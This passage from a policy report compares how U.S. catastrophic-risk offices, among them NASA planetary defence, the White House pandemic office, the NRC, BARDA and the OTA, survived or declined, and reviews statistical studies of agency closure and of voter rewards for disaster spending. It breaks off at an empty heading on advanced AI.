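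The system had an early test in June 2006, when NASA reviewed whether Discovery was ready to fly. The chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both voted against launching because foam might still break off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the Shuttle were damaged, and the flight ended safely. Although they could not stop the launch, their votes made the Administrator take personal responsibility for it. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' objections never reached the top officials who approved it.

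The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is NASA's nearest equivalent to the reactor committee. Congress created it in 1968 after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts. It has up to nine members and advises the Administrator and Congress, but has no power to stop anything. In April 2002 its departing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the Shuttle's safety, though he meant future flights more than the next few. NASA lost Columbia less than ten months later, from a cause he had not singled out. The whole panel resigned in September 2003 after criticism that it had been ineffective.

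### Small coordinating offices and large staffs

| Office | Headcount | Budget | Source of expertise | Reports to | Power to halt an activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA planetary defence | Average of 4.5 full-time equivalents since 2016 | $135.5 million (fiscal 2023) | Laboratories, universities and observatories | Planetary Science Division | None |
| ESA planetary defence | 18 named team members (2021) | A share of €955 million over three years for all space safety | Own staff, on-site contractors and a university | Space Safety Office (2021) | None |
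| CDC forecasting centre | About 100 planned | About $50 million a year | Own modellers and university partners | CDC director | None |
| NRC | About 2,800 full-time equivalents (fiscal 2024) | About $940 million | Own staff, national laboratories and an advisory committee | Five commissioners | Can order a reactor to shut down |
| NASA safety offices | Spread across headquarters and field centres | Mostly NASA's mission-support budget | Own staff, temporary teams and an outside panel | NASA Administrator | Can refuse a waiver or oppose a launch, but the Administrator can overrule them |

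Much of the difference in size comes from the offices' tasks. A planetary defence office has no operators to inspect or licences to suspend, so it would have little use for 2,800 staff. A regulator without its own inspectors would often have to borrow them from the industry it regulates. The table is therefore poor evidence that either model is more efficient.

A small office can achieve a lot through coordination when a strong outside community already exists. Astronomers around the world tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 when NASA's office had hardly any full-time staff, and others could easily check their measurements. A coordinating office has a much harder job if the best specialists work for companies with a stake in the answer, or if the data are secret, as with bioterrorism.

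The harm from understaffing is harder to measure. NASA's auditors documented missing plans and weak oversight of grants, and found that some NASA offices did not know which tasks the agency's planetary defence strategy had given them. They did not show that more staff at headquarters would have led to more asteroid discoveries, and the usual explanation for the missed survey goal is a lack of telescopes. But someone has to argue for a telescope over rival missions year after year, and an official who also supervises dozens of grants has little time to do that.

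A large staff costs more and can become too sympathetic to the industry it knows best, as Davis-Besse suggests, but it can do its own calculations and inspections. A much smaller staff can do some of this work. The CDC's centre planned for about 100 people, and NASA's engineering centre relies on a small core staff who know whom to call. An office probably needs at least enough permanent staff to repeat a contractor's most important calculation and to have different people award a grant and judge its results. NASA's asteroid programme fell below that minimum in fiscal 2013, when one executive oversaw $20.5 million.

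## Which offices lasted: case histories

An office for rare disasters has to outlast the officials who set it up, because the disaster may not come for decades. Five American offices have fared very differently. NASA's planetary defence budget grew about fortyfold in ten years, while the White House pandemic office lost its whole staff within two years of opening. The NRC kept its legal powers but lost much of its independence. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs, lost contracts but survived. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

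### Planetary defence

In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and a House committee asked NASA to plan a search for near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of them within ten years, and it got there around 2011. The 2005 law extended the goal to objects of 140 metres, but Congress provided no money for it. According to Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, the search limped along on less than $4 million a year, which was less than NASA's headquarters staff spent on travel. The money then rose quickly:

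| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | DART deflection test | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | – | 3.7 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | – | 40.5 |
| 2016 | 50 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| 2018 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2019 | 157 | 98 | 59 |

The scientific case had hardly changed since 2005, so Dreier looks for political causes. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon and decided to send them to an asteroid. That year it also requested five times as much money for asteroid searches, partly to find places for astronauts to visit. NASA proposed doubling the amount for fiscal 2014, when it wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and first had to find a suitable one. Congress later gave DART money before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Dreier suspects it did so because the Maryland laboratory managing DART had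 no other planetary mission to move on to.

Dreier is inferring motives from timing, but NASA's budget requests did cite the astronaut missions as reasons for the increases. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 is a less likely cause, because the White House had already settled its 2014 budget request. In 2017 NASA dropped the plan to move an asteroid, yet the planetary defence budget kept growing. By then NASA had a spacecraft to build and more telescopes to run, so a cut would have affected laboratories and universities.

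NASA founded the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, after most of the early growth, and Congress did not write the office into law until 2022. Neither step protected the office's largest project, the NEO Surveyor space telescope. In its fiscal 2023 request, NASA proposed about $40 million for the telescope, down from $143 million the year before, to free money for missions it considered more urgent. Congress provided $90 million, but the launch still slipped from 2026. NASA committed to launching the telescope by June 2028, with a cost baseline of $1.6 billion. David's *NASA or the Space Force* gives September 2027 as the earliest possible launch date.

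In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* describes the society and its partners' campaign against the cut. The appropriations committees of both chambers rejected the cut that summer, and in January 2026 Congress passed a budget that funded NASA in full. The White House tried again for fiscal 2027, and in September the society expected Congress to refuse again.

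Less work may get done even when Congress provides the money. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, September 2026* (2026) reported that NASA had awarded 1,188 new grants for basic research that fiscal year, about 15% below normal, and was on course for its lowest total in 15 years. NASA had spent its budget, but on fewer and larger grants. The centre that handles the awards had reportedly lost at least a fifth of its staff. These figures cover all of NASA's science, but the planetary defence office is exposed to the same problem because it depends heavily on outside researchers.

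Planetary defence has hardly any opponents, and the liveliest dispute is about who should run it. Peter Garretson, a defence analyst, told David that the task belongs with the US Space Force, which has a much bigger new budget. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, objected that the world would suspect any military of acting in its own country's interest. Schweickart has the better argument, because a deflection mission may have to launch when the chance of impact is only 1 in 5 or 1 in 20. European astronomers could check the American forecast, but other countries would still have to trust whoever deflected the asteroid.

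### The White House pandemic office

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the Obama administration created a health security and biodefence directorate on the National Security Council, the president's security staff. No law required it. Its head, Timothy Ziemer, left in May 2018, and the new national security adviser, John Bolton, dissolved the directorate and moved its work into another that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Critics said the White House had closed its pandemic office. Tim Morrison, who later ran the merged directorate, described the change as streamlining and said the work had continued. Both accounts are partly right, since some of the staff stayed, but the White House no longer had a senior official whose only job was health security. The Biden administration restored the directorate in 2021.

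Congress then tried to make a White House office harder to close. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general. According to a Think Global Health article by one of its former leaders, the office coordinated the federal response to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and mapped government spending on vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies.

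Published staff counts differ. The former leader recalls a team of more than 20 experts, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024. The larger figure may include people on loan from other agencies, who are common in White House offices. The Trump administration inherited six staff in January 2025, and all of them had left by the end of June.

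Accounts also differ on the role of Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who joined the White House in early 2025 and resigned that July. According to NOTUS, Parker led the pandemic office. The former leader says that Parker ran only the NSC's biosecurity directorate and that press reports confused the two jobs. The former leader's account is more specific, and the former leader knew both organisations. If it is right, the pandemic office had no director from January 2025 until July 2026.

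In July 2026, after outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola, the administration chose Sara Brenner to lead the office, according to a Holland & Knight legal newsletter (2026). Brenner was on loan from the health department. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, took a biological response post at the NSC. *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes a count of two employees, which probably includes Idowu. NOTUS counts one person in the office itself.

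*Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker by the health policy research group KFF, still listed Brenner as director of the pandemic office on 10 November. On 30 November the administration made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). It is unclear who, if anyone, now runs the office.

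The White House told NOTUS that the NSC and two other White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. The councils may be doing some of the work, and the office had given the NSC its outbreak playbook before the last of its own staff left. But new rules on dangerous virus research, due in 2025, were still unfinished in July 2026, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

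The 2022 law could not prevent any of this because only the president can appoint the director, who would normally hire the staff. Outsiders can do little except complain or ask questions. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested records on the White House's pandemic planning. No company or laboratory had lost a contract when the office emptied, so there was no industry to lobby for its return.

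### Executive Order 14300 and the reformers' case

Political pressure does not always make a regulator worse. The NRC has been under pressure to go easier on the nuclear industry for decades, and in 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it based its rules more on risk and results. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agency then spent two years working with the industry on a new inspection system, which it tested at eight reactors. Reactor owners liked the result, and so did a former head of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project.

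Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, goes much further. In it, he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against the most remote risks and ignoring the risks of other energy sources. He ordered the agency to revise its rules wholesale within 18 months. The order also called for fixed licensing deadlines, lighter oversight of existing plants, staff cuts outside reactor licensing, and a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military had already approved.

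Reformers have a serious case, much of it about cost and delay. The first reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania got its operating licence six years after its construction permit. The second, which was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took 13 years. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where two new reactors began running in 2023 and 2024, the builders had to take 180 design changes through the NRC's amendment process. Applicants also pay for reviews by the hour, and a slow review can put a start-up with little capital out of business. Congress cut the hourly rate for advanced reactor companies to $148 in fiscal 2025, less than half the normal charge.

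Reformers also complain that the NRC has often been strict about the wrong things. A consulting firm that utilities hired in 1994 found that inspectors demanded work the rules did not require, and 41% of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for refusing. The NRC's own inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 1997. After a scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the agency had begun enforcing every rule strictly, which drew attention to matters that were not very important for safety.

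Excessive caution can also lead to deaths. Longstreth and colleagues point out that nuclear power is far safer than coal once air pollution is counted, so blocking a safe reactor may do more harm than approving it. The NRC's safety goals limit the danger from reactors but not from whatever people use instead.

Reformers can also argue that the executive order only speeds up what Congress had already required by law. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write the new licensing route that became Part 53. In 2024 an overwhelming bipartisan majority told it to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The NRC did so in January 2025, and its mission statement now mentions "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

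The NRC now reviews applications faster. It finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. In early data, reviews of requests to raise the output of existing reactors took about 40% less time. The NRC (2026) reports that it also renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, a record. But TerraPower applied in 2024, and the workshops that helped to shorten reviews of existing reactors also began that year, before the executive order, so the order can explain only part of the improvement.

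### The NRC's independence

In its account of the order's first year, the NRC reported that it had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more by May 2026. Some of the finished rules were procedural, including one that gave the agency more freedom in how it holds the hearings the law requires before it licenses a reactor. The agency said in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) that this change would neither relax nor add safety requirements. It issued the rule without asking for public comment, which the law allows for procedural changes.

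In October the NRC went further and allowed companies to support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense). Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This can save repeated work if NRC staff actually check the data. A July proposal would also drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the assumption that any dose may do some harm.

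In November the NRC announced that its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on new designs and important safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Greg Halnon, in support. The change is one of the easier reforms to defend. The committee's most famous warning concerned a new design, the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the committee found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The Atomic Energy Commission approved construction anyway, and part of the fuel melted ten years later, without releasing radiation. Fermi 1 would still qualify for a full review under the new approach, as long as "novel" isn't defined too narrowly.

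Critics worry more about who controls the agency. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) cites three anonymous current officials who said the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes at their direction. Other parts of the account are on the record. Since February 2025, a White House office has had to review the agency's significant rules before the public can see a draft. If the office and the agency can't agree, the president decides. In June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, by email. The law lets a president remove commissioners for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson called the dismissal illegal. The agency lost more than 10% of its staff in a year.

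David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that a Department of Energy lawyer had spoken of the NRC "rubber-stamping" reactors that the department or the military had approved. Wright said he had refused. The remark became notorious, but another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time. NRC guidance from January 2026 supports this milder account, because it lets NRC staff observe the other departments' reviews but leaves commercial licensing to the NRC. Stephen Burns, a former chair, called the guidance a "good thing" and said the real test would be how the NRC treats designs that the departments have already approved.

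The White House argues in its defence that the NRC had held back a vital industry for decades. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists instead blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. Both explanations have some support. Gas prices and the Fukushima accident helped end the nuclear revival of the 2000s before anyone had fully tested the NRC's licensing process, but the changes at Vogtle also added to the builders' troubles.

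Licensing can be sped up without White House control of the rules, as it was under the 2024 law. White House review has slowed some of the agency's work. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still in review the following February. Longstreth and colleagues support many of the reforms but warn that the Atomic Energy Commission lost the public's confidence because of its double role.

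If weaker oversight made reactors more dangerous, the harm would take a very long time to detect. Suppose the yearly chance of a core melt doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 per reactor. With about 95 American reactors, the chance of getting through ten years without a melt would fall only from 91% to 83%. A decade without a melt would therefore be poor evidence that the reforms were safe, although politicians would probably treat it as proof.

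### BARDA's contracts

Drug companies have little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine, because almost nobody except the government will buy it. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy such products through Project BioShield. The government normally paid only on delivery, so companies had to fund years of risky development themselves. The first large contract, worth $877 million, went to a small company called VaxGen. VaxGen could not deliver its anthrax vaccine, and the health department cancelled the contract in December 2006. That same month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for the later stages of development as well.

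BARDA spends most of its money outside government, so its budget matters to manufacturers, research institutes and the members of Congress who represent them. It has helped dozens of products win approval, and in 2020 it was one of the main funders of COVID-19 vaccines. It also places few burdens on anyone. Companies like its contracts, and politicians in both parties can present its work as defence against terrorism.

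Relying on contractors brings its own problems. In 2012 BARDA began paying Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. When the pandemic came, workers there contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. According to a federal watchdog's 2021 report, officials in BARDA's parent office also spent millions of dollars of BARDA's money on unrelated costs, such as removing office furniture, so often that staff spoke of the "Bank of BARDA".

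BARDA's hardest test came in 2025. In May the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for pandemic flu vaccines, including one against bird flu. In August Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced the end of 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The department also turned down proposals from large companies, including Pfizer and Sanofi. Kennedy said mRNA vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, pointing out that the COVID-19 vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness and death, and that manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine within weeks when a new virus appears.

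Industry support did not save those projects, even though they used the technology behind BARDA's best-known success. But BARDA itself survived, and in November 2026 KFF still listed a director, Gary Disbrow. Outside supporters seem to protect an agency's existence much better than its technical judgement. A political leader who dislikes one kind of vaccine can redirect the money to another, and other companies will gladly take it.

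### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get technical advice without relying on the executive branch and lobbyists. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. It published about 750 studies, including some on catastrophic risks. A 1993 report estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, released upwind of Washington in the right weather, could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people.

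In the 1980s the US Office of Technology Assessment published sceptical studies of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and supporters of the plan attacked them. The office survived for about another decade. It closed because Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and had promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of the legislative budget, and had around 140 permanent staff. Critics said its studies took too long, often more than a year, and that Congress could get advice elsewhere.

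The office had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, persuaded the House to keep some of the office's work going, but the Senate refused and the final budget paid only to close it. Scientists admired the office, but few voters had heard of it and no district depended on it for jobs. No deadline forced members to read its reports, so a busy legislator could do without them.

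Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists legally, but it has no staff or money. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to revive it, but the final budget did not include the money. GAO expanded its own science and technology team that year and now does some of the same work. Offices that give legislators technical advice can last, since several European parliaments still have them, including Britain's, whose office dates from 1989.

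### Which explanations fit

| | Planetary defence | Pandemic office | NRC | BARDA | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Search goal in 2005, office in 2022 | 2022 law | 1974 law | 2006 law | 1972 law, still in force |
| Money | More than $100 million a year, mostly spent outside headquarters | Small staff budget | About $940 million a year, mostly from fees | Large contracts | About $22 million a year, mostly for studies |
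| Outside supporters | Laboratories, observatories and space enthusiasts | Public health experts | Reactor owners need its licences but want them faster | Drug companies and research institutes | Scientists and some legislators |
| Visible results | Asteroid discoveries and DART | Outbreak coordination, mostly out of sight | Accidents that did not happen | Approved vaccines and drugs | About 750 studies |
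| Cost to powerful interests | Very low | Low | High | Low | Occasional embarrassment |
| Outcome | Grew, with delays | Emptied in 2025, barely restaffed | Survived with less independence | Survived but lost projects | Closed in 1995 |

All five offices had legal backing, so that does not explain which ones lasted. The asteroid search stayed tiny for years after Congress gave it a legal goal, and most of its growth came before any law required NASA to have a planetary defence office. Congress had created both the pandemic office and the Office of Technology Assessment by statute, but both still lost all their staff.

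Visible results also don't explain which offices lasted. The planetary defence budget passed $150 million three years before DART reached its target. BARDA's best-known success did not protect its mRNA projects. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment despite its long list of published reports.

The costs an office imposes on powerful interests are a better explanation, but mainly for changes to what the office does. Of these offices, the NRC imposes the highest costs, which fall on reactor companies, and it has faced the strongest pressure to change its rules. But the pandemic office imposed almost no costs and still lost its staff. A small advisory office may disappear even without powerful opponents if a new leader wants to save money or distrusts the previous leader's staff.

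In the three offices that lasted, people outside the government would suffer a direct loss if the office stopped working. Planetary defence and BARDA pay laboratories, universities and companies, which will lobby for them. The NRC spends most of its money on its own staff, but reactor owners cannot legally operate without its licences. Few outsiders stood to suffer such a loss when the pandemic office or the Office of Technology Assessment closed, however useful the work had been. This is the only one of these explanations that fits all five outcomes, though it is easy to find a pattern in five cases after the fact. It also explains only survival, because reactor owners need a regulator but not necessarily an independent one.

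Changes of political control help explain the timing. The Office of Technology Assessment closed within a year of a new majority taking over Congress, and the pandemic office emptied within six months of a new president taking office. The NRC's loss of independence and BARDA's cancellations followed the same change of president. But planetary defence's budget had grown through several such changes, so a new government mainly threatens offices it has reason to remake or can easily do without.

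A law requiring an office still has some value when the office is empty. No law had required the NSC's health directorate, so critics couldn't accuse the White House of neglecting a legal duty when the directorate stopped being a separate unit in 2018. Because the pandemic office was required by law, critics could make that accusation in 2025, and the administration could appoint a new director a year later without asking Congress to create the post again. Congress could strengthen such a law by setting a minimum staff and a deadline for naming a director, but it would still have to be willing to punish a president who ignored them, for instance by withholding money the White House wanted for something else.

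## Statistical studies of agency survival and voter rewards

The five offices in the case histories differed in budget, supporters and task, so comparing their fates cannot show which difference mattered. Political scientists have tried to separate the causes by studying hundreds of American agencies. They have also used election results to test whether voters give politicians any reason to prepare for disasters.

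### Two counts of agency closures

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. He concluded that agencies are generally very durable, though not immortal.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that it had closed 251 of them by 1997 (59%, although the article gives 62%). Kaufman's figures imply that about 0.3% of agencies closed each year, while Lewis's imply 3.8%, more than ten times the rate.

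Most of the gap probably comes from how each man chose his agencies. Kaufman looked at only two dates, so he missed the many agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, found that 54% of 63 organisations from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the cabinet departments, and he admitted that his selection favoured survivors.

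Lewis also counted some reorganisations as closures. He defined an agency as closed if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work. Lewis's 59% is a better guide to a new agency's prospects than Kaufman's 15%, but it overstates how often the work itself stops.

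### How a survival model works

A simple percentage counts an agency that opened in 1995 and was still running in 1997 as a success, although it had hardly had time to fail. Survival models avoid this problem by estimating the hazard rate, the chance that an agency open at the start of a year will close during that year. The agency from 1995 then counts as two years without a closure. These models assume that every agency will close eventually, and Lewis warns that this could bias the results if some never do.

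Lewis used a common version called the Cox model:

yearly risk = baseline risk at that age × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the agency or of the political situation, such as 1 if a law created the agency and 0 if not. Each b is a number estimated from the data. For creation by law, b is −0.73, and e^(−0.73) is 0.48, so agencies created by law had about half the risk of closing that other agencies had. If an agency not created by law had a 4% chance of closing each year, it would have a 66% chance of lasting ten years. Halving the yearly risk would raise that to 82%.

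| Feature | Risk of closure is multiplied by | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Created by law | 0.48 | Strong |
| President from a different party than when the agency opened | 1.7 | Strong |
| One party controls both the presidency and Congress | 2.0 | Strong |
| New presidential administration | 1.2 | Weak |
| War | 2.6 | Strong |
| Designed to be temporary | 3.7 | Strong |
| Has its own line in the federal budget | 0.87 | No clear effect |

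The risk of termination was highest when one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress at an agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Lewis puts the combined increase at 236%, apparently by adding the separate percentages. But effects in a Cox model multiply, so his coefficients imply nearly five times the risk of an agency with friendly leaders and a divided government.

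All five offices in the case histories had some legal backing, so comparing them could not show whether a law helps an office survive. Lewis's much larger sample suggests that it does. A president can close an office created by executive order, but closing one created by statute normally takes an act of Congress. Congress may also tend to pass laws for agencies that already have wide support, which could explain part of the effect.

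### Independence and the New Deal agencies

Lewis later found that independence also protected agencies. According to Boin and colleagues, he found a significantly lower risk of termination for agencies that were outside existing departments, had leaders with fixed terms, and had limits on how many appointees could come from one party.

Boin and colleagues tested this on their 63 New Deal organisations and found that independent ones were more likely than others to close in their first five and a half years, but less likely after that. Organisations run by a board or commission followed the same pattern, with the change at about six and a half years. Being created by law had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for other features.

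Democrats created the New Deal organisations and usually closed them too. They held both the presidency and Congress at the time of 83% of the closures, so political enemies were not the main cause. Some organisations closed because they had finished their work. Organisations that provided relief from the Depression lasted only eight years on average.

The study's 1,854 yearly observations repeatedly cover the same 63 organisations, only 47 of which closed. The exact turning points are therefore very uncertain, although the researchers argue that the number of observations makes their conclusions robust. The results are still a good reason not to assume that independence protects a new office from the start.

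### How politicians learn about a young agency

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposed that an agency's risk of being abolished starts low, rises and then falls, as politicians find out which agencies are bad. One older theory held that new agencies are the most vulnerable because they have not yet built support, while another implied that they are the safest because the politicians who created them are still in power.

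In their model, a politician knows how much trouble the average agency causes but not how much a new one will. The evidence comes from occasional failures, or from acts that go against the politician's wishes. Successes rarely make the news. The politician in effect keeps a score, which, leaving aside its starting value, is:

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

An agency's score at age t is Z(t) − λt, where Z(t) is the total cost of its failures and disobedience so far and λ is the average agency's cost per year. The politician closes the agency if its score passes a barrier. Suppose the average cost is 2 units a year and the barrier is 10. An agency with a failure that costs 8 units in its second year has a score of 8 − 4 = 4 and stays open. If another failure costs 12 units in its third year, the score rises to 20 − 6 = 14 and the politician closes the agency. The barrier is higher than the cost of closure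 alone, because closure is very hard to reverse and waiting may bring better evidence.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out the temporary ones. The risk of termination peaked at about five years in the raw data, although their conclusion gives 12 years as the best estimate. The risk was clearly lower in several later years, so agencies do not seem to become steadily more vulnerable with age. The evidence for a safe early period is thinner, and any such period seems to last only about a year. The risk in the first year was about half that in the fifth, but it had already reached the fifth-year level by the second.

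The study also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government had a large deficit. This is surprising, since politicians usually justify closures as saving money. Carpenter and Lewis attribute the finding to the short-term costs of closing an agency, such as severance pay and moving its programmes elsewhere. The finding is less secure, because in one of their three models it lost statistical significance once they allowed for the number of new agencies created each year.

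Politicians would learn much more slowly about a catastrophic risk office. If the event it prepares for happens once every 30 years on average, there is a 72% chance that the office's first ten years will pass without one. Carpenter and Lewis expect the risk of closure to peak later for agencies whose failures are hard to observe. A bad office could therefore last a long time, and a good one would have little to show a sceptical new government. Regular exercises and forecasts of small events, such as harmless asteroid impacts, would give politicians better evidence for judging the office.

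None of this tests the explanation that best fitted the five case histories, that offices last when outsiders would lose directly from their closure. Carpenter and Lewis wanted to measure interest-group support but did not, because it can change from year to year and their data cover more than 6,500 agency-years.

### Voters and disaster spending

Politicians have more reason to fund disaster preparation if voters reward it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control.

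The researchers compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings. This rules out permanent differences between counties, such as one being both flood-prone and loyal to one party, but not local changes that happened at the same time as the spending.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Overall, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

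Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth:

- Cost of 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles: $6.7 million
- Resulting fall in damage over the next cycle: 0.105% of $47.0 billion, or $49.4 million
- Saving per dollar: 49.4 / 6.7 = $7.37

Flood defences and similar projects last longer than four years. Assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year, the researchers put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent.

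Even if the study's method is sound, its margin of error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 around the $15 estimate. The estimate is also an average for past projects, and the next project may be worth less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But preparedness would pay for itself even at the bottom of the range.

### Why voters ignored preparedness

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters do not reward preparedness spending. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, when it should have been easier to know which president to thank. Larger projects did not win votes either. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for catastrophic risk offices, because almost everything they do is a shared benefit.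 However, only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it in that form.

Voters sometimes support preparedness, especially after a vivid disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. This support can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the two questions were not identical.

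In the late 1990s, the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses and leaders on disaster preparation. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed 1.9 points more favourably in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this result as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

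Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in *Political Behavior*, which found that people opposed this spending less because they lacked experience with disasters than because they lacked information about the advantages of preparedness over relief. This explanation is more hopeful than short-sightedness because, if it is right, better information might increase support. The finding is consistent with the election results, because people can favour a policy without voting for the president who paid for it.

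Most of the disasters in the county study were far from catastrophic. In 95% of cases, a county had at least one event causing $50,000 or more in damage in the three years before an election. If voters do not reward preparation for storms and floods they see regularly, they will probably not reward preparation for something they have never seen, unless it already frightens them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, the government invested heavily in airport security, which passengers could see.

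### Formal survival and working capacity

The survival studies record whether an agency formally existed, not whether it could do its job. Lewis took his closures from a list in the *United States Government Manual*. He counted the Office of Technology Assessment as closed in 1995, although the law that created it is still in force. The White House pandemic office was also still established by law but had no staff by mid-2025, yet it would count as open for as long as the manual listed it.

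Carpenter and Lewis knew about this problem and left such cases out. They argued that governments rarely disable an agency without closing it, and that doing so often leads to formal closure. They gave two possible examples but no count. The omission matters most for the finding about laws. If a law makes an office hard to abolish, a hostile president has more reason to leave its posts empty instead. The halved risk of closure would then overstate how well a law protects the office's work.

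Other definitions have the opposite problem. *Organizational Demography* describes an approach that can treat even a change of name as the end of an agency's previous form. Its example is the Dutch air traffic control agency, which was renamed in 1998 but kept operating. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) distinguish ending an agency from ending a policy, since either can happen without the other. For a catastrophic risk office, a more useful record would show, for each year, how many staff it had, whether it had a permanent director, and whether it produced the work the law required.

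Few of the agencies in these samples dealt with catastrophes. Lewis also excluded advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the manual. His rules would admit the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but not its advisory committee on reactor safety, and probably not an office as small as NASA's planetary defence team. About 4% a year is a reasonable starting estimate of the closure risk for a new agency large enough to appear in the manual, but there is no comparable figure for a team of five inside a larger department.

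## Attempts to apply these methods to advanced AI

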